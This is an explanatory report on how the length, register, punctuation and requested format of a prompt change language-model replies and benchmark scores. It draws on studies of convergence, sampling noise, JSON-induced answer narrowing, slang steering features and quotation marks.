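# How sensitive language-model outputs are to prompt length, formality and punctuation, and what that means for elicitation

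## What does it mean for a model to be sensitive to its prompt?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text, called the prompt, and writes more text in reply. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when the prompt changes but the request stays the same. For example, a chemist would give the same answer to "What is the boiling point of ethanol at sea level?" and "ethanol boiling pt??", but a model sometimes gives different ones.

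*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists a typo, a reformatted list of options and an extra space among the changes that can move a model's test score by several points. This matters when comparing models, because every test score comes from a particular wording and the gaps between competing models are often small. It also matters for elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. This report considers changes to a prompt's length, punctuation, layout and register, which is how formal or casual, polite or blunt, its language is.

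### How a prompt becomes a reply

Before the model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, while a rare or misspelt one usually becomes several. Spaces, capitals, punctuation marks and line breaks are part of the tokens too, so the model receives "Answer:" and "answer :" as different sequences.

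From that sequence the model computes a number, the logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *y<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the leader rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. The software draws one token at random with these weights, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. At temperature 0 it simply takes the most probable token each time.

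A trivial edit to a prompt can produce a quite different reply. Changing a comma changes the logits, usually by very little. But if the two most likely next tokens have probabilities of 41% and 40%, a small change can reverse their order, and every later token then continues from a different text.

### Why form carries information

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. A model with only this training is a base model. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) points out that next-word prediction is decades old. Good prediction depends on using every available clue to the kind of text being predicted. Style and layout are strong clues, and nothing in this training rewards a model for ignoring punctuation. The words "In summary" usually come before a summary. Numbered clauses in stiff prose tend to come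 before more of the same, and a lowercase question with three question marks tends to come before a forum reply.

Most models that the public uses are instruction-tuned, which means that after pretraining, developers train them further to answer requests in ways people prefer. This seems to make them follow the style of the surrounding text less closely. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that when continuing a human text, base models generally keep to the style of its genre better than instruction-tuned models do.

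The best-known argument from training to behaviour comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression is the production of text one piece at a time, each predicted from what came before.) Their starting point is that a model looks for the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as maximising

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

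In a task with one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor alone should determine the output. But a trained model only estimates that factor, so several candidates remain plausible, and the second factor shifts the model towards text that is common regardless of the prompt. As predicted, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

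The probability of the input mattered less, as the researchers had expected from their argument. GPT-4 encoded likely sentences in the cipher with 21% accuracy and unlikely ones with 11%, but input probability had no significant effect on its accuracy in three other tasks. The researchers expect an unusual prompt to harm the answer mainly when the model needs something it could only have learned by seeing that particular input before, so being unusual is not enough on its own.

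Two further experiments directly tested wording and format. In one, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. They used numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten, to make memorised answers less likely. Both models did much better when the prompt began by mentioning the conversion, which is perhaps unsurprising because the mention is a hint. More oddly, both also did significantly better when a control prompt opened with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input" than when that sentence was left out, although it adds no information about the task.

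The other experiment used multiplication of three-digit numbers. GPT-4 was right 46% of the time when the numbers were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words, 35% in capitalized words and 17% in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". For GPT-4, only the alternating capitals differed significantly from the other formats, so the ordering of the first three may be due to chance. Tokenization is likely part of the explanation. The researchers note elsewhere that typos can split a word into unfamiliar tokens, and alternating capitals probably do the same.

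These results have limits. The researchers picked tasks on which the models made plenty of mistakes, used the plainest prompts, and claimed only that some forms are harder than others. They also left instruction tuning out of the analysis because they conjectured that it shapes a model less than the much longer prediction phase does. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) partly tested that conjecture. OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning, scored higher than its predecessors but still did better on likely than on unlikely text.

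Newer models are still sensitive to form. Romanou and colleagues found that, across six multiple-choice tests, the worst of several word-level changes, such as typos and stray spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning). *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes the mechanism behind this sensitivity as still poorly understood. The argument from training explains why form should matter at all, but we can't use it to predict which small changes, such as an added comma, will affect the output.

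### What counts as the same request

A meaning-preserving change is a change to a prompt's wording, punctuation or layout that a careful human reader would treat as the same request. Experimenters need a rule they can apply to thousands of prompts. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also requires the answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method to stay the same, so even a small edit such as adding "answer in one word" creates a new condition.

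Rewording a prompt can accidentally change what it asks. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite trivia questions. One question asked at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the model under test correctly answered Khartoum. When the rewritten version asked at which "geographical location" they meet, the model answered "Sudan's confluence". The researchers present this as prompt sensitivity, but a stricter reader would say that the question had changed, since it no longer asked for a city.

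In formal tests, a prompt's form comes mostly from its template, the fixed wording and layout around each test question. A template might put "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it. A delimiter is the character or string that separates these parts, often a line break. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares templates that differ only in details such as letter case and separators, across 50 open-source models. Few-shot prompts, which show some solved examples before the question, leave more room for the form to vary than zero-shot prompts, which show none.

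Three multiple-choice benchmarks come up again and again in this research:

- MMLU tests knowledge across 57 subjects in the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences and other fields.
- ARC-Challenge tests school-level science, with questions that simple word-matching methods got wrong.
- GPQA tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, with questions that are hard to answer by searching the web.

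### The text, the answer and the score

Changing a prompt can alter the text of the reply, the answer it contains, or the score it receives, and these do not always change together. In an invented example, four prompts ask how many minutes there are in two and a half hours, and a simple program gives one point to any reply that contains the characters "150".

| Style of prompt | Reply | Answer | Score |
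|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 150 minutes. | 150 | 1 |
| Casual | That's 150 mins! | 150 | 1 |
| Very polite | There are one hundred and fifty minutes. | 150 | 0 |
| Terse | 180 | 180 | 0 |

Going from the plain prompt to the casual one changes only the text of the reply. The very polite prompt gets a correct answer but loses the point because the program looks for digits. Only the terse prompt leads to a wrong answer, and if the reply had been "90" instead of "180", the answer would have changed again but the score would not. The program uses rule-based scoring, which marks answers by string matching or by the probability the model gives each answer option. A judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the correct one, would probably have given the polite reply its point. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) traces much of the reported sensitivity to scoring rules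 like this one.

Real replies can also differ in wording while giving the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, sent each question to a model ten times and measured separately how often the full text and the extracted answer stayed the same. On 250 questions about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times for 95% of the questions, but never wrote the same full text all ten times.

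A model's total score can also stay the same when its answers change. For example, on a 100-question test, a model might get questions 1 to 70 right with one template and questions 31 to 100 right with another. Both scores are 70, but on 60 questions the model was right with only one of the templates. Researchers therefore use more than one measure. Output consistency is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer under every template. Spread is the highest score minus the lowest across a set of prompts, so scores of 68, 71, 73 and 74 have a spread of 6 points. In the 100-question example, the spread is zero and consistency is at most 40%.

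### Prompt effects and sampling noise

Atil and colleagues kept the prompts unchanged across ten runs and set the temperature to 0, which in theory should have produced identical replies. On some tasks, accuracy still differed by 5 to 15% between the best and worst run. The models they tested dated from 2024 or earlier. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, but that three runs of one task all had a success rate close to 96%.

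Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the leftover variation to how servers batch requests. The company sent one request, for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Batch size depends on traffic and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the rounding errors differ slightly. When the company fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 replies matched.

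A different reply to a reworded prompt does not by itself show that the rewording had an effect. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly with either wording. If we send each version once, the chance that one reply is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, so nearly half of such comparisons would suggest an effect that does not exist.

It takes many samples to tell the effect of a prompt change from chance variation. If 100 samples from each version of a prompt give 60 and 66 correct answers, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 7 points, so the 6-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 samples from each version and the same percentages, the standard error drops to about 2 points and the gap is very probably real.

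Spread is especially prone to noise because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores. If ten equally good prompts are each run once on 100 questions, and every question has a 60% chance of a correct answer, the expected spread is about 15 percentage points. Real tests are usually less noisy, since models get many questions right or wrong nearly every time, but some of any measured spread is still noise.

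Comparing two prompts question by question can detect smaller differences than comparing their total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. Two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance threshold if the analyst compares only their totals. Matching the models' results on each problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. The same arithmetic applies to two prompts for one model.

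Many studies of prompt sensitivity run each prompt only once. Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

The first part of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second comes from the same question being answered correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. They found that the second part can make up as much as half of the total. But with only one run per wording, the second part also includes sampling noise, so they call it an upper bound on the effect of wording. If every question had a 60% chance of a correct answer regardless of wording, this method would attribute practically all the variation to the prompts.

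*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by taking 100 samples for every pairing of 12 models with 10 prompts. The task was to think of uses for a plastic bottle. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and repeated sampling from the same model and prompt accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and sampling for 34%. The 36% doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because five of the ten prompts changed the strategy, for instance by giving the model a creative persona, and only four made small edits such as new phrasing or spelling mistakes.

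## How does the style of a prompt change the style and content of the reply?

In *GPT-3* (2020), Arram Sabeti gave OpenAI's GPT-3 base model the title and author of an invented short story, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik, and had it write the opening. The prompts differed only in the sentence above the title. One began "Here is an award winning short story:", another "Here is a short story:" and another "I wrote this short story plz enjoy:". Sabeti ran each of four prompts five times and judged that the stories got worse in the predicted order. In one "award winning" story, a crowd watches a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In a story from the prompt Sabeti expected to do worst, children find strange things in the ground and their "parents called scientists right away".

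Sabeti was the only judge and knew which prompt had produced each story, so this is weak evidence about quality. But it fits the argument from training, since "plz enjoy" is a clue to the sort of text that follows. Sabeti also concluded that when GPT-3 fails at a task, the prompt may be the cause. Better-controlled experiments show that the style of a prompt also affects what instruction-tuned models write.

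### How closely models match their partner

Convergence is a model's tendency to write in the style of the text it is answering. People also do this with each other, mostly without noticing. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) compared models with people on everyday dialogues by learners of English, film scripts, and interviews from the American radio network NPR. The study used 16 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Each model read at least five turns of a conversation and then wrote the next turn. The researchers measured how similar that turn was to the one just before it, and did the same for the human speaker's actual turn and for a line picked at random from another conversation.

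To compare the lengths of two turns, *a* and *b*, they used the formula

$$1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b}$$

For turns of 40 and 60 words, the difference is 20 and the sum is 100, so the score is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. Two turns of equal length score 1, and turns of 10 and 60 words score about 0.29.

Testing 16 models on three collections gave 48 cases. In 62.5% of them, the model matched the length of its partner's turn significantly more closely than the human speaker had. In 79.2%, it reused significantly more of its partner's words than the human had, and in 35.4%, it reused significantly more of its partner's proper nouns, such as the names of people and places.

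The result for length is less impressive than it sounds. The human speakers matched each other's length significantly better than random lines did in only one of the three collections, the everyday dialogues, so the human baseline was low in the other two. The researchers also cut replies off at 40 tokens, which is shorter than the average turn in the radio interviews (48 words) and must have affected how well the lengths could match.

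Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than base models, which often brought them closer to the human level. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* likewise reports that base models keep better to the style of a text they continue. Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models converge more because their training rewards a close fit to the input, while instruction tuning encourages a model to add new information. Proper nouns were the exception, as instruction-tuned models repeated names from the previous turn more often than people did.

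Some of the difference comes from fixed habits of the models. Instruction-tuned Gemma models used conjunctions such as "and" more than people did, which lowered their match with partners who used few. In one dialogue, a shop assistant says that the over-the-counter medicine is on a shelf. The largest Gemma base model replied "Thank you," while its instruction-tuned version replied "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The largest Llama base model used quantifiers such as "some" less than people did, at similar rates whether or not the previous turn contained one. Such a model will match a partner who also rarely uses quantifiers, even though it hasn't adapted to that partner.

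Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used a measure that avoids this problem. For any feature, such as the use of a negation, it is

$$P(\text{reply has it} \mid \text{previous turn has it}) - P(\text{reply has it})$$

Suppose 30% of a model's replies contain a negation, but the share rises to 50% when the user's message contains one. The score is then 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A model that used negations at the same rate whatever the user wrote would score zero. The measure can also separate how much the model adapts to the user from how much the user adapts to the model.

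The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chats with ChatGPT. In English, the model scored an average of 0.068 on function words (small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions) and the users 0.035. On common nouns, the model scored 0.442 and the users 0.141. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapted to each other in two collections of human dialogue. The model also adapted more than its users in all seven of the other languages tested, and the gap did not consistently widen or narrow during a chat.

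The noun figure probably overstates stylistic matching, because a useful answer to a question about a recipe has to mention the recipe. Function words are better evidence because they depend less on the topic. All the chats were with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, both now old, but the result is in the same direction as the one for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

People seem to converge for social reasons, such as getting along with someone. Blevins and colleagues propose that models instead converge because they are pretrained on complete documents, which often have one author and therefore one style.

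### What models write when the prompt gives no cue

When a prompt gives no cue about style, models seem to write formally. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), people and models wrote emails as players in a game. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more and were sometimes curt or annoyed. When a model rewrote a human email, it moved the email towards the models' usual style, and the emails that started furthest from that style changed the most.

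Training data may explain part of this default. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) notes that early models were trained mostly on web text, but that the data leaned heavily towards formal, edited prose and included little informal everyday language. Instruction tuning then shifts a model's style towards whatever its trainers prefer.

A model's default style also limits how well it can match someone else's. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) tested whether four models could write like Reddit and YouTube users of higher and lower social status. All four could shift their style somewhat, particularly when the prompt was explicit about status, but they generally had trouble matching the users' level of formality. A reply's style therefore probably falls between the prompt's style and the model's default.

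### Hedges, tag questions and "we"

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether small differences in how people phrase a request change the document they get. They took 427 real writing requests from WildChat: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in a softened version and a direct version. The softened version had more hedges (words like "perhaps" that weaken a claim), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words such as "we" and "our", and the direct version had fewer. Earlier research on language and gender associates the softened style with women and the direct style with men, and the researchers wanted to know whether models serve the two groups differently.

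GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model, all from 2023 or 2024, each received both versions. Softened requests generally led to replies with shorter words and easier sentences. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications and weakest for resignation letters, where the sample was small.

The differences were consistent but small. The table shows averages for GPT-4's replies. The formality score rises with the share of nouns and similar words relative to verbs, and the grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The formality and politeness figures come from the main experiment, and the rest come from a follow-up that also told the model what name to sign with.

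| Measure | Emails: softened | Emails: direct | Job applications: softened | Job applications: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Letters per word | 4.92 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| Grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Politeness markers | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Length in words | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 |

The differences in formality, word length and grade level are statistically significant for both kinds of document. But few readers would notice a change of less than half a school grade. For resignation letters, the difference in formality is significant in the paper's text (p = 0.033) but not in its detailed results (p = 0.239).

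The study provides little evidence that softened requests get shorter replies, although its abstract says they do. In the main experiment, word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, and in the follow-up it did not differ significantly for any kind of document.

The replies to softened and direct requests were about equally polite, even though the softened requests contained between 7 and 60 times as many politeness markers. Van Koevering and Field suggest that the models choose how polite to make a document based on its type. This makes sense, because an email to a professor should be polite even if the student asks for it brusquely.

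In a small extra test, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own documents and judged which author seemed more competent. It rated 67 pairs as ties, chose the document from the direct request 25 times and the one from the softened request 11 times, and gave two unusable answers. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because they ran each comparison only once and left out emails.

The follow-up also tested whether the models were reacting to the user's apparent gender. Half the requests asked for a signature with a name common among women and half with one common among men. The names had no significant effect on any measure, while the phrasing had about the same effect as before.

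#### Does mirroring explain the difference?

Van Koevering and Field concluded that simple mirroring, or convergence, in which a less formal request gets a less formal reply, cannot account for the differences in GPT-4's replies. They tested how well each property of the request predicted the same property of the reply. The predictions accounted for at most 34% of the variation in replies (R²) for measures of length and complexity, and at most 8% for formality, politeness and a measure of confident language.

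A low R² does not support that conclusion for formality. The two versions of a request differed by about 15 points on the formality scale, and the emails written in reply differed by about 3. Suppose mirroring fully explained the 3-point gap, with each extra point in the request adding a fifth of a point to the reply. If replies also varied for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 7 points, R² would be only about 4%. Most of the variation between emails comes from what they are about, so even a complete explanation of the gap would account for little of the total.

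Some features of the softened requests reappeared in the replies. Emails averaged 1.5 hedges instead of 1.0, and job applications contained about twice as many collective words. In another, more informative test, the researchers estimated how much of the difference in complexity came from these carried-over features. The features explained only part of it, and only for a few measures. The models therefore seem to change their overall style as well as repeat the user's hedges. This would still count as convergence in the broad sense, because the reply moves towards the register of the request.

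#### Is "let's write this together" the same request?

One direct request in the study was "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team", and the model's reply began with the email's subject line. The softened counterpart was "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team". This time the model said it would be happy to help and suggested a basic structure to start from before giving a draft.

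A human assistant might well do the same, since "Let's write this together" can be a gentle way of saying "write this" or an invitation to collaborate. The difference in the reply also affects the measurements. The researchers calculated their scores from the text of the response, so a chatty opening would lower the formality score even if the email that followed were just as formal.

Other rewrites changed the request more clearly. One student had asked for help writing an email to a professor about a homework grade. The softened version was a request for advice ("guide me on how to write" the email), and the direct version described the situation but contained no request. The softened version of a request to improve a sailing instructor's cover letter added an instruction to bring out her passion for the water.

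Van Koevering and Field had three people compare 60 of their rewrites with the originals, and the majority judged that 57 kept the same task. A rewrite can keep the same task and still change the meaning, for example by adding a wish about the content of a cover letter. The raters also found the softened rewrites less realistic than the direct ones, with average scores of 3.4 and 4.3 out of 5, so some of the effect may come from odd phrasing. The study shows that models respond to the combined changes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hedges.

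The same problem is worse in *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong. It reports that commanding prompts reduced hedging in replies to subjective questions from 2.4 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the commanding prompts included the words "No maybes, no qualifiers", and the mild ones invited the model to share caveats. The models were following these instructions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of tone. *Imperative Interference* (2026) comes closer to isolating tone by phrasing the same instruction either as a command ("Do X") or as a statement ("X is the case"). The effect depended on the language of the prompt.

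### What happens when the writer is less fluent

If models match the style of a request, people who write in a second language might get worse prose back. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied this in *Lost in Translation*, using real writing requests from Chinese users. A model translated each request into English several times, at different levels of skill in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). One request began "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" at the lowest level and "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates" at the highest.

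The researchers gave 5,000 such prompts to 34 open models, many of them from 2025 and 2026. Replies to prompts with poor grammar and spelling had about as few errors as replies to other prompts. This is a clear limit on convergence, because a model that simply continued the text in the same style would have made mistakes too.

Weak organisation and vocabulary did carry over from prompts to replies in three other models, according to a judge model. Prompts with thinner content also got thinner replies. So someone who uses a model to make up for limited English may get text that is correct but less well organised than a fluent writer would get. Across all 34 models, less fluent prompts also tended to get replies of somewhat lower overall quality.

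The result for organisation and vocabulary needs some caution. It comes from three models and depends on a judge whose scores correlated only moderately (0.47) with the known proficiency of human learners. The five skills also rise and fall together in the prompts, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. This overlap may explain why, in the same analysis, better grammar and mechanics in the prompt went with slightly worse writing in the reply, which is implausible as a real effect. A prompt with weak content may also simply leave out details the model needs.

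### When the form of the reply changes its content

The changes described so far mostly affect how a reply sounds. The form a prompt asks for can also change what the model says, even when the question stays the same.

Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked 44 models 31 questions that have many acceptable answers. Thirty were like "Name a tree", and one was "Pick a word". The ordinary version of each prompt ended by asking for one word only. The other ended by asking for JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, and supplied a template with a slot for the word. Each model answered each version four times.

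Asking for JSON made the models' answers more alike. When the models could pick any word, "serendipity" made up 41% of answers to the ordinary version of the prompt and 64% of answers to the JSON version. The number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

Parikh's main measure is surprisal, which is how unexpected a model's answer is given the other models' answers. An answer that matches a share *p* of the others has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits, so a word that half of the other models gave scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter gave scores 2. Averaged over all questions and models, surprisal fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58. This is roughly the difference between an answer that 29% of the other models gave and one that 33% gave, so the average effect was modest.

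The change was much larger for some models. DeepSeek-V3.2, which gave some of the most unusual answers in the ordinary version, fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Six models changed by a statistically significant amount, all towards the common answers. Models that already gave common answers had little room to change.

In most categories, JSON made the most common answer even more common. The top answer changed in only 3 of the 31 categories, all of which had a weak favourite before. For insects, for example, it changed from "ant" (43%) to "butterfly" (60%).

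Individual models sometimes switched answers completely between formats. Parikh looked for cases where a model regularly gave an answer that was not the most common one, and ran those 20 more times in each format. JSON significantly changed the answers in 53% of these cases. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra always named mango as a fruit in the ordinary version and always named apple in JSON. JSON also created new preferences. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its colour in the ordinary version but always chose it in JSON, so testing it in only one format would have given a misleading picture of its colour preferences.

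The effect seems to depend on the specific format rather than on structure in general. XML, another data format, had almost the same effect as JSON. YAML and CSV had no significant effect across all the questions, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Models get extensive practice at answering in JSON and XML when they use software tools, and Parikh thinks this training is the main reason. But YAML and CSV also concentrated the answers to "Pick a word", which suggests that models learn something about data formats from ordinary text as well. Using software to force the output into valid JSON narrowed the answers only slightly more than asking for JSON did.

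Parikh tried only one wording for each format, so the wording may have caused some of the effect. The JSON version also omitted the instruction to reply with one word, although its template had room for only one. The narrower range of answers matters for surveys, brainstorming and recommendations, where many answers are acceptable. It does not show that JSON makes a model less accurate when there is one right answer.

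The type of document a model is writing can also change its choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 15 countries on six traits, some subjective, such as which has "better vibes", and some factual, such as life expectancy. The models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated purpose. The researchers compared every pair of these contexts for each model and trait. Preferences differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, when chance would produce about 5%. Relative to its own average, every model leaned towards richer countries when the prompt stated no purpose and towards poorer ones in the video script.

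Changing the context had a far larger effect than rewording the prompt or changing the temperature. But changing the context also changes the meaning of the request, because a Reddit post and a news article differ in audience and purpose as well as register. A careful human writer might also make different choices in each. The results still show that a bare question is not a neutral way to find out a model's preferences, because the answers differ systematically from those in other settings.

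### Register inside the model

Researchers have also looked for representations of a prompt's style inside the model. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the model represents register internally, researchers should be able to read it from the activations and change the output by altering them.

Van Koevering and Field trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations of a 28-layer Llama model whether a request was softened or direct. It was right 96% of the time at layer 1 and 99% at layer 5. A similar classifier identified whether the signature was a woman's or a man's name only 72% of the time.

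The high accuracy is not surprising, because softened requests contain more words like "maybe" and a classifier could do well by detecting those words rather than register in general. To see which layers affect the output, the researchers also replaced the activations for a softened request with those for its direct version, one layer at a time. This changed the model's predictions most in the early layers, but the effect was almost as large in later ones. It was largest at layer 0, where the classifier had done no better than chance. Replacing activations at layer 0 is much like giving the model the other prompt, so the result is weak evidence that register has a particular location in the model.

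To keep word choice from revealing the register, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian in which the same word has either a literal or a slang meaning. For example, "fire" is literal in a sentence about a big fire in London and slang in "That movie was straight fire". Because the word is identical, only the context can show its register.

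They studied Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model, with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, about 131,000 in this case, of which only a few are active at once. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active on slang uses than on literal ones:

$$\Delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{slang}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{literal})$$

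They then took the 100 features with the highest values in each language. At layer 20, ten features appeared on all three lists. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared less than one feature on average and never more than seven. Most of the features linked to slang belonged to only one or two languages, but a small group was common to all three.

To test whether these ten features affect what the model writes, the researchers combined them into a single direction, *v*, and added it to the activations, *h*, at every token the model generated:

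$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α should make the text more informal, and a negative α more formal. The model continued the opening "Yo, that party was..." with "LIT last night!" when α was positive and "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" when it was negative.

The same adjustment worked in six languages that were not used to find the features, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average formality of the text in these languages fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Most of the change was on the informal side, perhaps because the model's normal output is already fairly formal. Adjusting random features did not have this effect. The informal completions also used each language's own slang instead of translated English expressions.

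This is the best evidence so far that a model has an internal representation of informality that is partly independent of particular words, and that this representation influences the output. The evidence comes from one model, and the formality scores come from GPT-4o-mini, whose scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.62). The slang and literal sentences also differ in meaning and mood, so the features may represent something broader, such as casual enthusiasm. The researchers also did not test whether a casual prompt makes the reply casual by activating these features, which would connect the features to convergence.

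## How much can punctuation, quotation marks and separators change an answer?

Changing a punctuation mark usually doesn't change a model's answer, but in some tests a single character has changed the score by tens of points. The largest effects come from the characters that separate solved examples in few-shot prompts. Researchers know much less about the effect of quotation marks, although people often use them in prompts.

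### Quotation marks

Quotation marks show that a writer is mentioning a word instead of using it. The question *Is "long" shorter than "short"?* has a simple answer (yes, by one letter), but it barely makes sense without the marks. Quotation marks also show where a piece of text starts and stops. In *Translate the note Call me tonight and keep it short*, a reader can't tell whether "and keep it short" belongs to the note or is an instruction to the translator. Removing the marks from requests like these can change or obscure their meaning, but in many other prompts a careful reader would not miss them.

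Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, trained several models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 4 to 256 examples formatted with a template. Some templates gave a sensible instruction, such as *Are we justified in saying that "..."?* Others replaced the instruction with irrelevant text, such as a remark about zoning in American cities, but kept the quotation marks around the second sentence and the question mark after it. The models learned about equally fast with both kinds of template.

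Webson and Pavlick then removed the quotation marks and question marks. With the irrelevant templates, accuracy fell substantially for ALBERT and T0 but not for T5. With the sensible instructions, removing the marks made no significant difference to ALBERT or T0, and T5 did better at some training sizes. Perhaps the marks were the only sign in the irrelevant templates that the second sentence was something to judge, while the sensible instructions already made this clear. That wouldn't explain T5's results.

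The researchers removed quotation marks and question marks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The three models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the researchers adjusted those parameters to each template. A chat model's parameters don't change while it answers a prompt.

Direct evidence on newer models is limited. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can tell a post that uses harmful language from one that mentions it in order to object. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation. It then flagged as harmful 16% of the objections it had misclassified, compared with 5% of those it had classified correctly. The researchers note that people often leave out quotation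 marks in informal posts, so a model has to rely on other clues. But the study didn't compare the same post with and without quotation marks, so the results don't show how much the marks would help.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Quote*, tested the second job, marking where a passage starts and stops. Each conversation contained several passages that the final question could be about, and the model had to answer about the one the user meant. With nothing to show which passage that was, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 28% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 21%. Putting a tag at each end of the passage raised accuracy only to 34% and 30%. Copying the passage into the question raised it to 83% and 78%.

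So the models could answer the questions but mostly failed to use the tags. Quotation marks might work better, since they are far more common in ordinary text than this experiment's "emphasize" tags. Even so, repeating a passage seems safer than marking it, at least with small models.

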